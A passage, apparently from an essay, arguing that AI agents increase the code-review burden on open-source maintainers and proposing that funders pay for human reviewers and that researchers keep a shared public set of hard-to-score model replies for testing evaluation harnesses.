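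The shortage of reviewers is likely to get worse, because agents produce more code for the same few people to review. AI companies offer maintainers some help, but mostly by giving them more agents. In March, Willison reported that OpenAI was giving core maintainers six months of a $200-a-month plan, following a similar offer from Anthropic. That is worth $1,200, or about two days' pay for an engineer earning $150,000 a year. A funder who wants agents to help a shared tool should therefore pay for someone to review the agents' work.

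Private harnesses would also do less harm if they all had to pass the same tests. JavaScript engine developers share a test set called test262, which Ladybird's developers relied on for their translation. Alignment researchers could keep a public collection of model replies that are hard to score, each with its correct score. The reply beginning "A common mistake is B" would have revealed the fault in Harness 2 within seconds. Somebody would have to maintain the collection and settle disputes about scores, but it would be far smaller than a harness, and any laboratory's agent could use it.
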